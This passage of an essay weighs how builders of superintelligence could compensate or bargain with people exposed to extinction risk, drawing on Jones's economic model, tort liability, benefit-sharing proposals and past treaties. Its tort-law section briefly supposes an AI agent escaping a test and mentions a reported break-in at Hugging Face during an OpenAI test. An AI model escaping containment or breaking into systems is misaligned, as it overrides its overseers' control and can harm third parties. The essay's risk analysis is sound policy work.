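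Applied strictly, that standard would also rule out driving, because no motorist has the consent of every pedestrian. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two ways to avoid this result. The first holds that small enough risks violate no right, and the second lets people infringe rights if they pay compensation. Both have serious practical problems. Warren would instead ask whether someone has begun an aggressive act, but admits that this test doesn't obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Launching superintelligence has more in common with those than with a robbery.

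Nozick could not find a principled threshold for unacceptable risk, but wherever it lies, a 1 per cent chance of killing someone is surely above it. Few courts would excuse a driver who exposed each passing pedestrian to that much risk.

### What a 1 per cent risk would cost

Economists price small risks by looking at what people accept for taking them, such as the extra pay in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death, which is called the *value of a statistical life*. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) uses $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per remaining year.

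At that rate, compensating one person for a 1 per cent risk of death costs $100,000. Compensating all 8.2 billion people would cost $820 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output and 27 times the market that Anthropic described to investors. Even if a builder could raise the money, the recipients could not spend it all, because the world would not produce enough for them to buy.

For larger risks, the compensation people require rises faster than the risk does. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death might not accept $5 million for a 1-in-2 chance, even though the payment has grown in proportion to the risk. This is because extra money matters less to people the more they have, and they can't spend it if they die.

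In one version of Jones's formula, the compensation a person needs rises quickly with the risk. Well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is the person's consumption as a multiple of the American average of $40,000 a year, and death has a value of 0. An average American therefore starts at 6 and can never reach 7, however rich they become. To accept a 10 per cent risk of death, that person needs a well-being of 6/0.9, or about 6.67, if they survive. This requires three times as much consumption, or an extra $80,000 a year.

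| Risk of death | Extra consumption needed per year | Total over 40 years | Price at a flat $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,600 | $103,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $18,500 | $740,000 | $500,000 |
| 10% | $80,000 | $3.2 million | $1 million |
| 14% | $1.7 million | $67 million | $1.4 million |
| 15% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | $1.5 million |

Multiplying the risk by a flat rate of $10 million gives a sum that is accurate at a risk of 1 per cent, far too low at 10 per cent and meaningless above one in seven. Many objectors put the risk from superintelligence above one in seven, so the flat rate would not give a sum they would accept.

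Valuing lives according to local incomes would reduce the total for a 1 per cent risk to around $135 trillion, because the average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average. But an American would receive $100,000, while someone in a country with a fortieth of the income would receive $2,500 for the same risk. People in poor countries may accept less because they need money more, which is no evidence that they value their lives less. Under the formula in the table, anyone who lives on less than about $5,700 a year has negative well-being, so their death would be counted as an improvement. Jones notes that there are reasons to think a year of life can't be worth less than what a person consumes in it.

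Equal payments would avoid ranking people by income. A builder could give everyone about $16,000 for the same $135 trillion. A poor country might well accept that amount while a rich one refused, and the poor country's consent would then partly reflect its poverty.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The $820 trillion excludes what people might gain from superintelligence. Jones includes those gains in his model and calculates how large a risk of extinction they would justify. In the model's simplest version, each year of using advanced AI makes people 10 per cent richer and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration.

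The answer depends heavily on *risk aversion*, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a level of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a level of 2, which gives the formula behind the table above, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not use the AI at all at either level of risk aversion.

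Jones then considers a single gamble at the moment of launch. In the scenarios, AI either raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year or makes people infinitely rich at once, and it may also double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
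|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1 per cent risk. That is half the one-in-seven limit for cash payments, because Jones assumes that people's incomes would otherwise keep growing by 2 per cent a year, which gives them more to lose. Longer lives justify much more risk than wealth does, because in this model extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does.

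Two people could agree that the risk is 10 per cent, share an attitude to risk and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence, because one expects it to double lifespans and the other expects only faster growth. If Aguirre is right that controllable AI tools could provide the cures without superintelligence, the lower limits on acceptable risk, which assume only faster growth, apply.

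Discounting the future less can raise or lower the limits. The limits for infinite wealth alone fall to 3.1 per cent at a risk aversion of 2 and 0.9 per cent at 3. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the limits rise above 90 per cent, because future generations would live longer too. Many people who worry about extinction would find that result perverse. Jones concedes that in his model a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and that many people would be more cautious about extinction.

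The model also describes what is best for people on average, so it is of little help in working out whom a builder would have to compensate. Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble and richer or more cautious people to be less willing, so a launch could be worth the risk on average but not for millions of people.

Jones leaves out safety research, though he notes that waiting may be best while researchers can still lower the risk. An online extension of his model, also called *The AI Dilemma*, included pauses. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code, and the new results favour a pause in some cases. Jones has since written a paper, cited in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), on how much society should spend to reduce the risk.

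### Payment before the event

Nozick found a way for people to benefit from compensation for their own deaths. Suppose a builder must pay $10 million to the estate of anyone it kills. A person could sell the right to that payment, while alive, to a company that would collect if the builder killed them. If the risk of that were 1 per cent, the right might sell for nearly $100,000.

Letting people sell their right to compensation to a company could work for a factory explosion, but not for extinction. Everyone at the company would die too, so the builder would never have to make the promised payment.

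Compensation must be paid before the launch, as in Caplan's end-of-the-world bets, unless it comes out of the gains from a successful launch. Builders will probably prefer to promise a share of the gains, because they don't have $820 trillion to pay upfront. Jones's limits also assume this kind of compensation, since people in his model get richer only if they survive. The parties would still need to agree on the shares before the launch, because afterwards the objectors could no longer withhold consent. The objectors would also have to trust the builder to keep its word, and some of the old and sick would die before they could collect.

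Payment in advance has a different weakness. A builder that pays a flat sum saves no money by being careful afterwards.

### Charging developers through the courts

Tort law lets people sue those who injure them, which is supposed to make carelessness expensive. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that current tort law can't do this for AI, because most of the expected harm would come from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would pay nothing more if the disaster were even worse.

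Weil would use punitive damages, which courts add to a successful plaintiff's compensation. When an AI system caused a smaller harm that its developer could pay for, the court would also charge the developer for having risked an uninsurable catastrophe. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil would combine this with strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were careful, and with compulsory insurance that increases as models become more dangerous.

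Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage, and a court finds that the same lapse carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $82 billion. If only one such lapse in ten leads to a lawsuit, the court must charge ten times that, or $820 billion, for developers to face the full cost. For a lapse with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is $82 trillion even before that adjustment, more than any company could pay. The proposal therefore works best for risks far smaller than the ones most objectors fear.

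This approach also depends on minor accidents happening before a major one. The break-in at Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in 2026 might have counted as a minor one. But in a post for LawAI, a legal research organisation, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that give no warning. He adds that courts could not hold a leading laboratory responsible for harm that resulted from its progress pushing rivals to race more recklessly.

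Developers might also learn to prevent smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and he wants punitive damages to depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. To apply this rule, courts would need good evidence about a catastrophe that had never happened, and the two sides' experts would presumably disagree about it as much as other people do.

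Even if the method worked, it would do more to deter builders than to compensate the people they endanger. Punitive damages normally go to whoever brought the lawsuit. Someone in Kenya exposed to the same one-in-a-million risk by an American company would probably get nothing, unless governments collected the money and shared it between countries.

### Safety, delay or a veto instead of money

Compensation can take forms other than cash. In Nozick's airport example, the airline might pay to soundproof a house and then make up any remaining loss in its value. Stronger safeguards would be the equivalent for superintelligence. If a life is valued at $10 million, halving a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $410 trillion to the people exposed. The builder would only have to pay for the safeguards, which could cost far less.

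Countries that negotiate separately may still choose cash. Suppose a builder offers a country of 10 million people $1 trillion, or $100,000 each, to accept a 1 per cent risk. The builder could instead spend the money on safeguards that cut the risk to 0.9 per cent. Those safeguards would be worth $82 trillion to the world but only $100 billion to that country, so its government would do better to take the cash. If every government reasoned this way, people would receive a lot of money but face more danger than they would have chosen together. Objectors therefore have good reason to negotiate for safety as a group.

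A longer delay benefits only some of the people it affects, because about 60 million people die in each year of waiting. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the first year of waiting saves about 8 million expected lives when the risk starts at 1 per cent and 410 million when it starts at 50 per cent. Objectors who believe the risk starts at 1 per cent are therefore asking the sick to make a sacrifice for a small gain in everyone's safety, while those who believe it starts at 50 per cent are asking for a delay that would help the sick as well.

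A veto lets objectors decide for themselves whether an offer is good enough, without having to persuade a tribunal of what their lives are worth. It also leaves them better off if no deal is reached, so they can bargain for better safeguards, a longer delay or more money. But in practice a government would hold the veto, and it could sell its consent and keep the proceeds while its citizens took the risk. To prevent this, a treaty could allow governments to exchange their consent for safeguards or delay but not for cash.

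That restriction would hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. Someone with little money and a short life expectancy might sensibly prefer $16,000 now to a safeguard that lowers a distant risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone can also check whether a payment has arrived, while even experts may not know whether a safeguard works. Safeguards don't compensate people who object to superintelligence however safe it is, and many of them would refuse the money too.

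## Sharing benefits and making payments between states

Most governments can neither build superintelligence nor stop someone else from building it, but they still have things to offer a builder. They can sign a treaty, enforce export controls, refuse to host a secret data centre or promise not to start their own project. In return, builders could offer *benefit-sharing*, arrangements that give other countries access to the gains from advanced AI as income, computing power, models or ownership.

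### What a state could receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups ways to share AI's benefits by stage of production. A country with leading AI companies could share the resources that go into AI, access to the finished systems, or the money those systems earn. Some supporters want poorer countries to grow faster, and others want those countries to control their own technology. Governments with leading AI companies may mainly want allies, customers and support for common safety rules.

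Income is the most flexible benefit, because a government can spend it on hospitals as easily as on AI. Computing power would help a country build models for its own languages and industries, but only if it also had engineers, data and electricity. Free access to models would not reach many people, since about a third of the world lacks reliable internet access. Even people who are online may be unable to afford paid models. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of an average annual income in low-income countries.

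Governments could also receive shares in AI companies or a say in what the companies build. These benefits would affect a state that fears being left behind differently from one that fears catastrophe.

| What the state receives | If it feels excluded | If it fears catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Money to spend as it likes | Compensation, but no extra safety |
| Computing power | A chance to build its own AI industry | Little, and more places where someone could build dangerous AI |
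| Access to models | Better services and higher productivity | Help with defence against cyberattacks and pandemics |
| Ownership | Income that grows with the industry | A financial interest in going ahead |
| A say in decisions | Influence over how builders use AI | A chance to delay or prevent a launch |

A benefit can win a government's consent only if the builder could otherwise withhold it. As Dennis and colleagues point out, AI may spread through ordinary markets anyway. By early 2025 the leading chatbots were on sale in most countries, and people had downloaded free models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. A government would be foolish to give up its veto for a product its citizens can already buy, so the builder would have to offer something better, such as models it keeps from the public or a share of the profits.

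In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. The United States stays about as strong relative to another country if it gives that country money or monitored access to a model, but the balance changes if it hands over the model itself, offensive weapons or a veto over launches. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI, because a winner might later stop paying. The distinction is blurry, since a large enough payment that nobody can take back also gives the recipient power.

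Sharing can also leave the recipient weaker. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect most such schemes to strengthen the United States and China and force poorer countries to choose a supplier. They note that earlier promises to share the gains from medical research and space exploration rarely reduced the imbalance of power. They suggest that a country with a market as large as India's could demand better terms, including the means to develop its own systems.

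### Paying for consent and paying for restraint

A builder can pay a state to accept superintelligence, or pay it not to build its own. Payment for acceptance depends on the harm the state expects, and every country could claim it because every country is exposed. Payment for not building depends on what the state could have gained by building. Only countries with a plausible project could claim it, so the money would go mostly to countries that are already powerful. Kenya, for example, faces much the same danger as France but would receive less for not building because it has less to give up.

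An objector should settle payment for its consent before the launch, because that consent isn't needed afterward. Restraint has to continue year after year, so it is natural to pay for it in instalments and stop if the recipient starts building.

Justen proposes benefits mainly as a way to secure restraint and cooperation. The United States might give rivals defensive AI tools if they gave up certain high-risk projects and did not steal American models. It might give Taiwan military protection and money in return for secure supplies of chips and tighter controls on sales to competitors. With a safer lead, American developers could slow down and test their systems with less risk of being overtaken. But Justen acknowledges that an American government could also use the lead to race ahead.

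Paying for restraint can reward the wrong behaviour. Justen warns that a state expecting to be paid to slow down might speed up first to raise its price. Critics of a 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea had a similar worry. The United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two civilian reactors for freezing its plutonium programme, while countries that had never started such a programme received no comparable offer. The deal collapsed within a decade, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

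Suppose the leading state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race to superintelligence and its rival has a 20 per cent chance. Victory is worth 100 to either, but racing carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Racing is then worth 72 to the leading state and 18 to the rival. If the rival drops out and this removes the danger, they have 100 to divide, which is 10 more than the combined value of racing. Splitting that 10 equally gives the leading state 77 and the rival 23.

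If the leader had already shared technology that raised the rival's chance of winning to 40 per cent, the same calculation would give the rival 41 for dropping out and leave the leader only 59. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology leads a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. A leader that wants a rival to hold back should therefore offer it something other than technology that would help it race.

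### The Windfall Clause, Intelsat for AGI and open investment

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, each AI company would promise to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, such as a sizeable fraction of the world's output. Making the promise early has a low expected cost, because no company knows whether it will ever earn that much. The promise also needs no agreement between governments.

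But companies have little reason to make a binding promise, and shareholders have a strong reason to resist if the money starts to arrive. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, under which investors' returns above a cap would go to a non-profit organisation. Dennis and colleagues reported that OpenAI planned to abandon this structure to attract investors, and the company removed the cap in October 2025. The payments may also be small. If a company gave away a tenth of a $1 trillion annual windfall, each person on Earth would get about $12 a year. Payments would not give objectors any more say over a launch.

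In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a joint project in which governments would have ownership and votes. He models it on Intelsat, an organisation through which countries jointly owned communications satellites from the 1960s. "Intelsat for AGI" would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would eventually build superintelligence. Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

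Countries would vote according to their ownership shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote. The last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that refrained from unauthorised frontier training and did not attack members. These countries could also buy access to approved models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

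The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. For major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down. The project would also split the encrypted models among the founders so that the United States couldn't simply seize them.

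This gives the founders a real check on American power, but most objectors would not be represented among them. MacAskill admits that the membership is unjust to most of the world's people and defends it as possibly the only feasible way to limit control by one country. The reserved ownership would be divided among countries in good standing, half in equal shares and half by population. If all of the roughly 200 countries qualified and the project earned $1 trillion a year, a country of 10 million people would receive about $31 per person a year, and India about $6. Even the larger sum is far below the $100,000 that compensated an American for a 1 per cent risk of death in the earlier calculation.

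MacAskill's project is also not designed for people who want superintelligence delayed. It would fund training runs three to ten times larger than otherwise, which he expects to bring AGI sooner. He accepts this because a project far ahead of its competitors could slow down or stop at dangerous moments. An objector who doubted that the members would do so would be offering restraint and getting a faster programme in return.

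Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal, from a 2025 working paper, would keep AI development in private companies. Governments would regulate these companies, strengthen their corporate governance and protect foreign investors against expropriation, while people and governments worldwide could buy shares. This could begin without a new world institution because company law and stock markets already exist. A country that expected AI to destroy its industries could partly protect itself by owning shares in the companies that replaced them.

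However, a one per cent stake in a company valued at $1 trillion costs $10 billion, which is more than many governments spend in a year. The poorest people could buy the fewest shares, whereas nobody has to buy Plan A's citizens' dividend. A small shareholder also can't prevent a launch, and the host government could still tax, regulate or seize the company. Buying shares might weaken a government's opposition by giving it a reason to want the company to succeed, without making superintelligence any safer.

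### Whether sharing technology spreads the danger

Computing power and models can help people do harm as well as good. Dennis and colleagues worry that wider access would help someone develop biological weapons, and that more developers at the frontier would increase the pressure to skimp on testing. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can't recall it if it later discovers a dangerous ability.

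Justen lists ways to limit the damage. The United States could share older models, or narrow ones limited to medical work or managing supply chains. It could also run models slowly on its own computers, monitor users' requests and refuse dangerous ones. Dennis and colleagues also suggest having cloud companies check that customers don't use shared computing power to train high-risk models.

These precautions make the benefits less reliable, because a builder that can cut off a dangerous user can also cut off a government whose votes it dislikes. A country that closed its own AI laboratories in return for monitored access might lose that access and have no laboratories to fall back on. Cash that has already been paid is harder to take back, and it is less dangerous to share unless the recipient spends it on a rival project.

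The longest test of this kind of exchange is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers. Other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from countries that have it. The five powers also promise to pursue disarmament in good faith. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and nearly every country has joined the treaty.

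It is hard to say how much the peaceful technology contributed, because alliances, American and Soviet pressure, and fear that neighbours would follow also kept countries from building bombs. Most members have never run a nuclear power station and may have valued their neighbours' restraint more than reactors. Many still complain that the five powers have kept their nuclear weapons.

Sharing nuclear technology also helped some countries towards a bomb. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Justen notes that Atoms for Peace, an American programme begun in the 1950s, may have contributed to the spread of weapons. A member can also get close to a bomb without leaving the treaty. Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what ordinary power stations need, while claiming its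 right to civilian technology.

One advantage of AI over reactors is that a company running a model on its own machines can monitor every request and stop answering, whereas Canada couldn't switch off a reactor in India. But a government that receives chips or training methods is more like India, because it can put them to new uses after the political relationship changes.

### Fur seals

A dispute over fur seals is a rare case in which a verdict can be compared with a bargain on the same issue. The seals bred on the Pribilof Islands in Alaska, which the United States owned, but Canadian crews killed them at sea. The United States arrested the crews and claimed a right to protect the herd. In 1893 it went to arbitration with Britain, which handled Canada's foreign affairs. The tribunal rejected the American claim and set hunting rules, which did not bind Japan. *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration*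 (2024) describes the arbitration as a failed attempt to save the seals.

Hunting seals at sea was wasteful. According to *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a history by the American ocean agency NOAA, a hunter who shot a female effectively killed three seals, because her nursing pup and unborn young died too. On land, hunters could choose young males that the herd could spare. If everyone stopped hunting at sea, there would eventually be more skins to share.

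*The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* divided the gains from seal hunting among the United States, Britain, Japan and Russia. The countries with breeding islands kept control of hunting on land. The United States and Russia each gave 15 per cent of their annual catch to Canada and 15 per cent to Japan. Japan, which also had a breeding island, gave 10 per cent of its catch to each of the other three. If the Americans took 20,000 skins in a season, Canada and Japan would each get 3,000 without sending out a ship.

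The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each at the start, as an advance on their skins. Each was normally entitled to at least 1,000 American skins a year, or $10,000 if the United States suspended the hunt. But the United States could withhold both the skins and the payments if its herd fell below 100,000, so both countries had a stake in the herd's recovery.

Any party's navy could seize a ship caught hunting at sea, though the ship's own country would hold the trial. All four countries closed their ports to sea hunters and banned imports of skins that lacked an official mark. Indigenous people could keep hunting from canoes with traditional methods. The treaty ran for 15 years, after which any party could leave on a year's notice.

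In 1912 Congress stopped the American hunt for five years, and the herd recovered. The treaty lasted until the Second World War. Hickling (2023), in *The Alaskan Fur-Seal Crisis*, found that the parties never agreed on why the seals were declining, even after several joint scientific inquiries. They still agreed to pay for restraint. This is good evidence that a bargain can succeed where research and a tribunal have failed. However, this bargain took more than 25 years to reach. All four governments also wanted plenty of seals for hunters to kill, and none had to accept money for something it considered a crime.

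### The ozone fund

By 1990 industrial countries had agreed under the Montreal Protocol to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but China and India had not joined. Both could expand production of the same chemicals for refrigerators and cancel out other countries' cuts. They wanted money and access to substitute chemicals before joining.

In *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) proposed a fund to cover developing countries' "all agreed incremental costs". The fund would pay the extra cost of switching chemicals, such as converting a factory, while the owner would still pay the ordinary cost of running it. After several days of heated talks in London that June, India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would urge her government to join the Montreal Protocol (Los Angeles Times, 1990). China had made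 a similar announcement the day before. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* states that 17 countries had joined since the London meeting.

Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the protocol. A country that refused the money therefore risked losing markets and supplies as well.

Down To Earth's *The road ahead* calls the fund pivotal to developing countries' decision to ratify. It also reports that world consumption of the chemicals fell by about 75 per cent between 1986 and 1995. Most of that fall can't be credited to the fund, because industrial countries had to cut first and developing countries had extra time. The stronger evidence is that developing countries later phased out the chemicals too, then accepted limits on the replacements, some of which warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026)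 reports that almost all parties had met their first targets for those replacements by October 2026. The fund had approved $174.5 million for initial plans in 91 countries, an average of less than $2 million each.

Recipients did not always think the payments were fair. *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, by the Indian organisation Development Alternatives, estimates that the switch would cost India $1.6 billion, while the fund had approved about $24 million over four years. The organisation complained that the definition of incremental cost left out many real costs and kept changing. Because the parties had to agree on which costs counted, donors could limit how much they paid even after promising to cover incremental costs.

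The bargaining resumes every three years. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) puts the average contribution until then at about $500 million per three-year period. The fund's expert panel estimated that it would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported from the talks in Kigali. Donors settled on $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), which is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate. Repeated payments let donors punish cheating, but also allow them to pay less.

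*Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) examines why China and India ratified the protocol and warns against copying the deal elsewhere. One reason for caution is that the deal cost relatively little. The early budgets of the protocol's fund were less than $170 million a year, whereas Dennis and colleagues expected the computing for one AI training run to cost as much as $1 billion by 2027.

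### The seabed

Diplomats have also tried to divide the gains from a technology before anyone earned them. Under the Law of the Sea Convention of 1982, minerals on the deep seabed outside national waters are the "common heritage of mankind". A new authority would license mining, share the proceeds and run its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private applicants would have to identify two sites and give one to the authority for the Enterprise or developing countries. The authority could also require applicants to sell the Enterprise their technology, and it would limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

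The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention. They had much of the technology and capital for mining, and could expect to mine without signing. Without their participation, developing countries' share would be worth very little.

In 1994, negotiators dropped the compulsory technology sales and the production limits, and required the Enterprise to start with joint ventures on commercial terms. They also gave groups of states, including the largest investors, the power to block decisions in the authority's council. Developing countries kept the reserved sites and the principle of shared proceeds. Germany, Britain, Japan and most other industrial countries then joined.

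The rewrite attracted more members but gave up much of what poorer countries had won. States agreed to it easily, partly because metal prices had fallen and large-scale mining seemed far off. The United States had objected most strongly, and its Senate still never approved the convention. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining in international waters under American law. No company had begun commercial mining there by then, so after three decades there were still no proceeds to share.

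AI-producing countries could demand similar revisions to a treaty that promised equal ownership of superintelligence. They would have less reason to wait than in the seabed case, and more to lose by sharing. Developing countries would do better to settle the terms while nobody is sure who will win, but even then they would need to give the likely winners a reason to stay in the treaty.

### Yasuní and the pandemic agreement

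In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave about a fifth of the country's oil reserves in the ground under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries contributed $3.6 billion. That was about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. By 2013 the fund for these contributions had received only about $13 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the target. Correa cancelled the offer, and drilling began in 2016.

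Foreign governments had little reason to pay. They would benefit from the forest and the lower emissions whether or not they contributed, and a later president might drill anyway. Some donors also feared that other oil producers would demand similar sums. Companies that asked to be paid not to build superintelligence could face the same reluctance, even from governments that wanted them to stop.

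In August 2023, after the offer had failed, about 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in that part of the park without compensation. The state oil company closed the first well a year later, and the government expected closing the rest to take until the end of the decade. Ecuador's voters, unlike foreign donors, had authority over the oil, but no single electorate has comparable authority over superintelligence.

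The World Health Organization's pandemic agreement can't take effect until members agree on an annex about how to share benefits. WHO members adopted the main agreement in May 2025 but left out this annex, which would set the terms for exchanging dangerous pathogens for vaccines and medicines. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their production of the relevant products during a pandemic, at least half of it as donations.

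*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposals. African governments want countries to keep control of their samples and raw data and release them only to users who accept binding terms. The European Union would build on existing laboratories and databases, with different terms for different users. It argues that strict contracts from the first stage of research would slow scientists down, burden small companies and lead some users to bypass the system.

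Much of the dispute is about whether access to virus data or agreement on benefits should come first. Once a company has a virus's genetic sequence, the country that supplied it has little left to bargain with. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes Algeria's warning, on behalf of African countries, against "access by design and benefit by convenience". But a company needs to know that it can use the data before it spends money on a vaccine.

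WHO member states missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. On 13 November, they had still not finished and were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Governments had already accepted the principle of exchanging access to pathogens for benefits "on an equal footing". An agreement on superintelligence that left payments to a later annex could stall in the same way. Objectors would be worse off if the rest of the agreement took effect first, because a company could launch a superintelligence before states had agreed on each one's share.

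### Conditions that superintelligence lacks

The seal and ozone treaties worked because the payers gained more than they paid, and the recipients could do without what they gave up. Countries that stopped hunting seals at sea still received skins, and refrigerator makers could use other chemicals. For superintelligence, the nearest substitute would be controllable AI tools of the kind Aguirre describes, or the expert-level AI in Plan A. Nobody yet knows how much of the cures and wealth hoped for from superintelligence either would deliver.

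Governments could also check that they were getting what they paid for. A customs officer could look for an official mark on a sealskin, and an inspector could check whether a factory had changed its equipment. Officials can similarly count AI chips, but they can't yet measure how much safer a model has become. An agreement to pay countries for limiting their chips would therefore be easier to run than one to pay builders for making superintelligence safe.

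Trade restrictions supported both treaties, and they look promising for AI too. Because so few companies make advanced chips, a coalition could withhold them from countries that refused to join. MacAskill's project relies on this. But the coalition would need the United States, because American companies design most of the chips, and it would lose much of its leverage if China learned to make equally good ones.

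Payments over superintelligence would be much harder to finance than those in earlier agreements. Sharing seal skins and contributing to the ozone fund cost rich countries so little that domestic opposition hardly mattered. Only five of 31 donor countries exceeded even the UN aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. AI may produce enough wealth to make larger transfers affordable, but much of it would arrive only after other countries had consented to superintelligence or refrained from building it.

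Both treaties could also survive some cheating. If a crew killed seals at sea, a patrol could seize the next ship, and if a factory secretly made banned chemicals, the ozone layer would recover more slowly. The other parties could withhold payments and negotiate again. But a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage or cause a catastrophe, and withholding its next payment would then accomplish nothing.

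## Trades between people with different moral views

The parties to a dispute over superintelligence often want quite different things. This can make a deal easier to find, because each side may care little about something that matters a great deal to the other. In contrast, the governments that divided the seal catch all wanted skins, and the members of the Montreal Protocol all wanted to protect the ozone layer.

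In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, but he thinks animals don't matter morally and eats meat for convenience. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to charities for the poor. Paul makes a small sacrifice and raises several hundred dollars a year for his cause, while Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Either can end the arrangement at any time.

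Ord calls a trade *pure* if both sides think the result is morally better, and *mixed* if one side gains in some other way. Victoria could make a mixed trade by paying a stranger to stop eating meat. An objector who paid a company to postpone superintelligence would be making a similar trade, since the objector would gain morally and the company financially.

People who directly oppose each other on the main issue can still trade if they agree about something else. In Ord's version of the gun-control example, Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to rival campaigns, then agree to give it all to Oxfam instead. The trade can still work if bias leads each to think their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then value the two campaign donations together at $500 for their own cause, so both should still switch if they think a dollar does more than a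 quarter as much good at Oxfam as in their campaign. Supporters and opponents of a ban on superintelligence could likewise stop funding rival lobbyists and give the money to safety research.

### Two problems of trust

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria can't watch Paul's meals, so she has to trust him to keep the deal. The usual remedies are to ask for receipts, to renew the deal only while both sides comply, or to have each side deposit money that it loses if it cheats. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong in itself is also a safer partner than someone who judges acts only by their results, because the second person may feel obliged to cheat when nobody would find out.

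Victoria also has to trust that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway. If he would have, she has paid for nothing. No contract can settle this, and Paul may not know either. The problem is worse in a longer deal, because nobody can say what Paul would otherwise be eating in ten years. Ord therefore expects moral trade to work best over short periods, such as a year, and between people who know each other's character.

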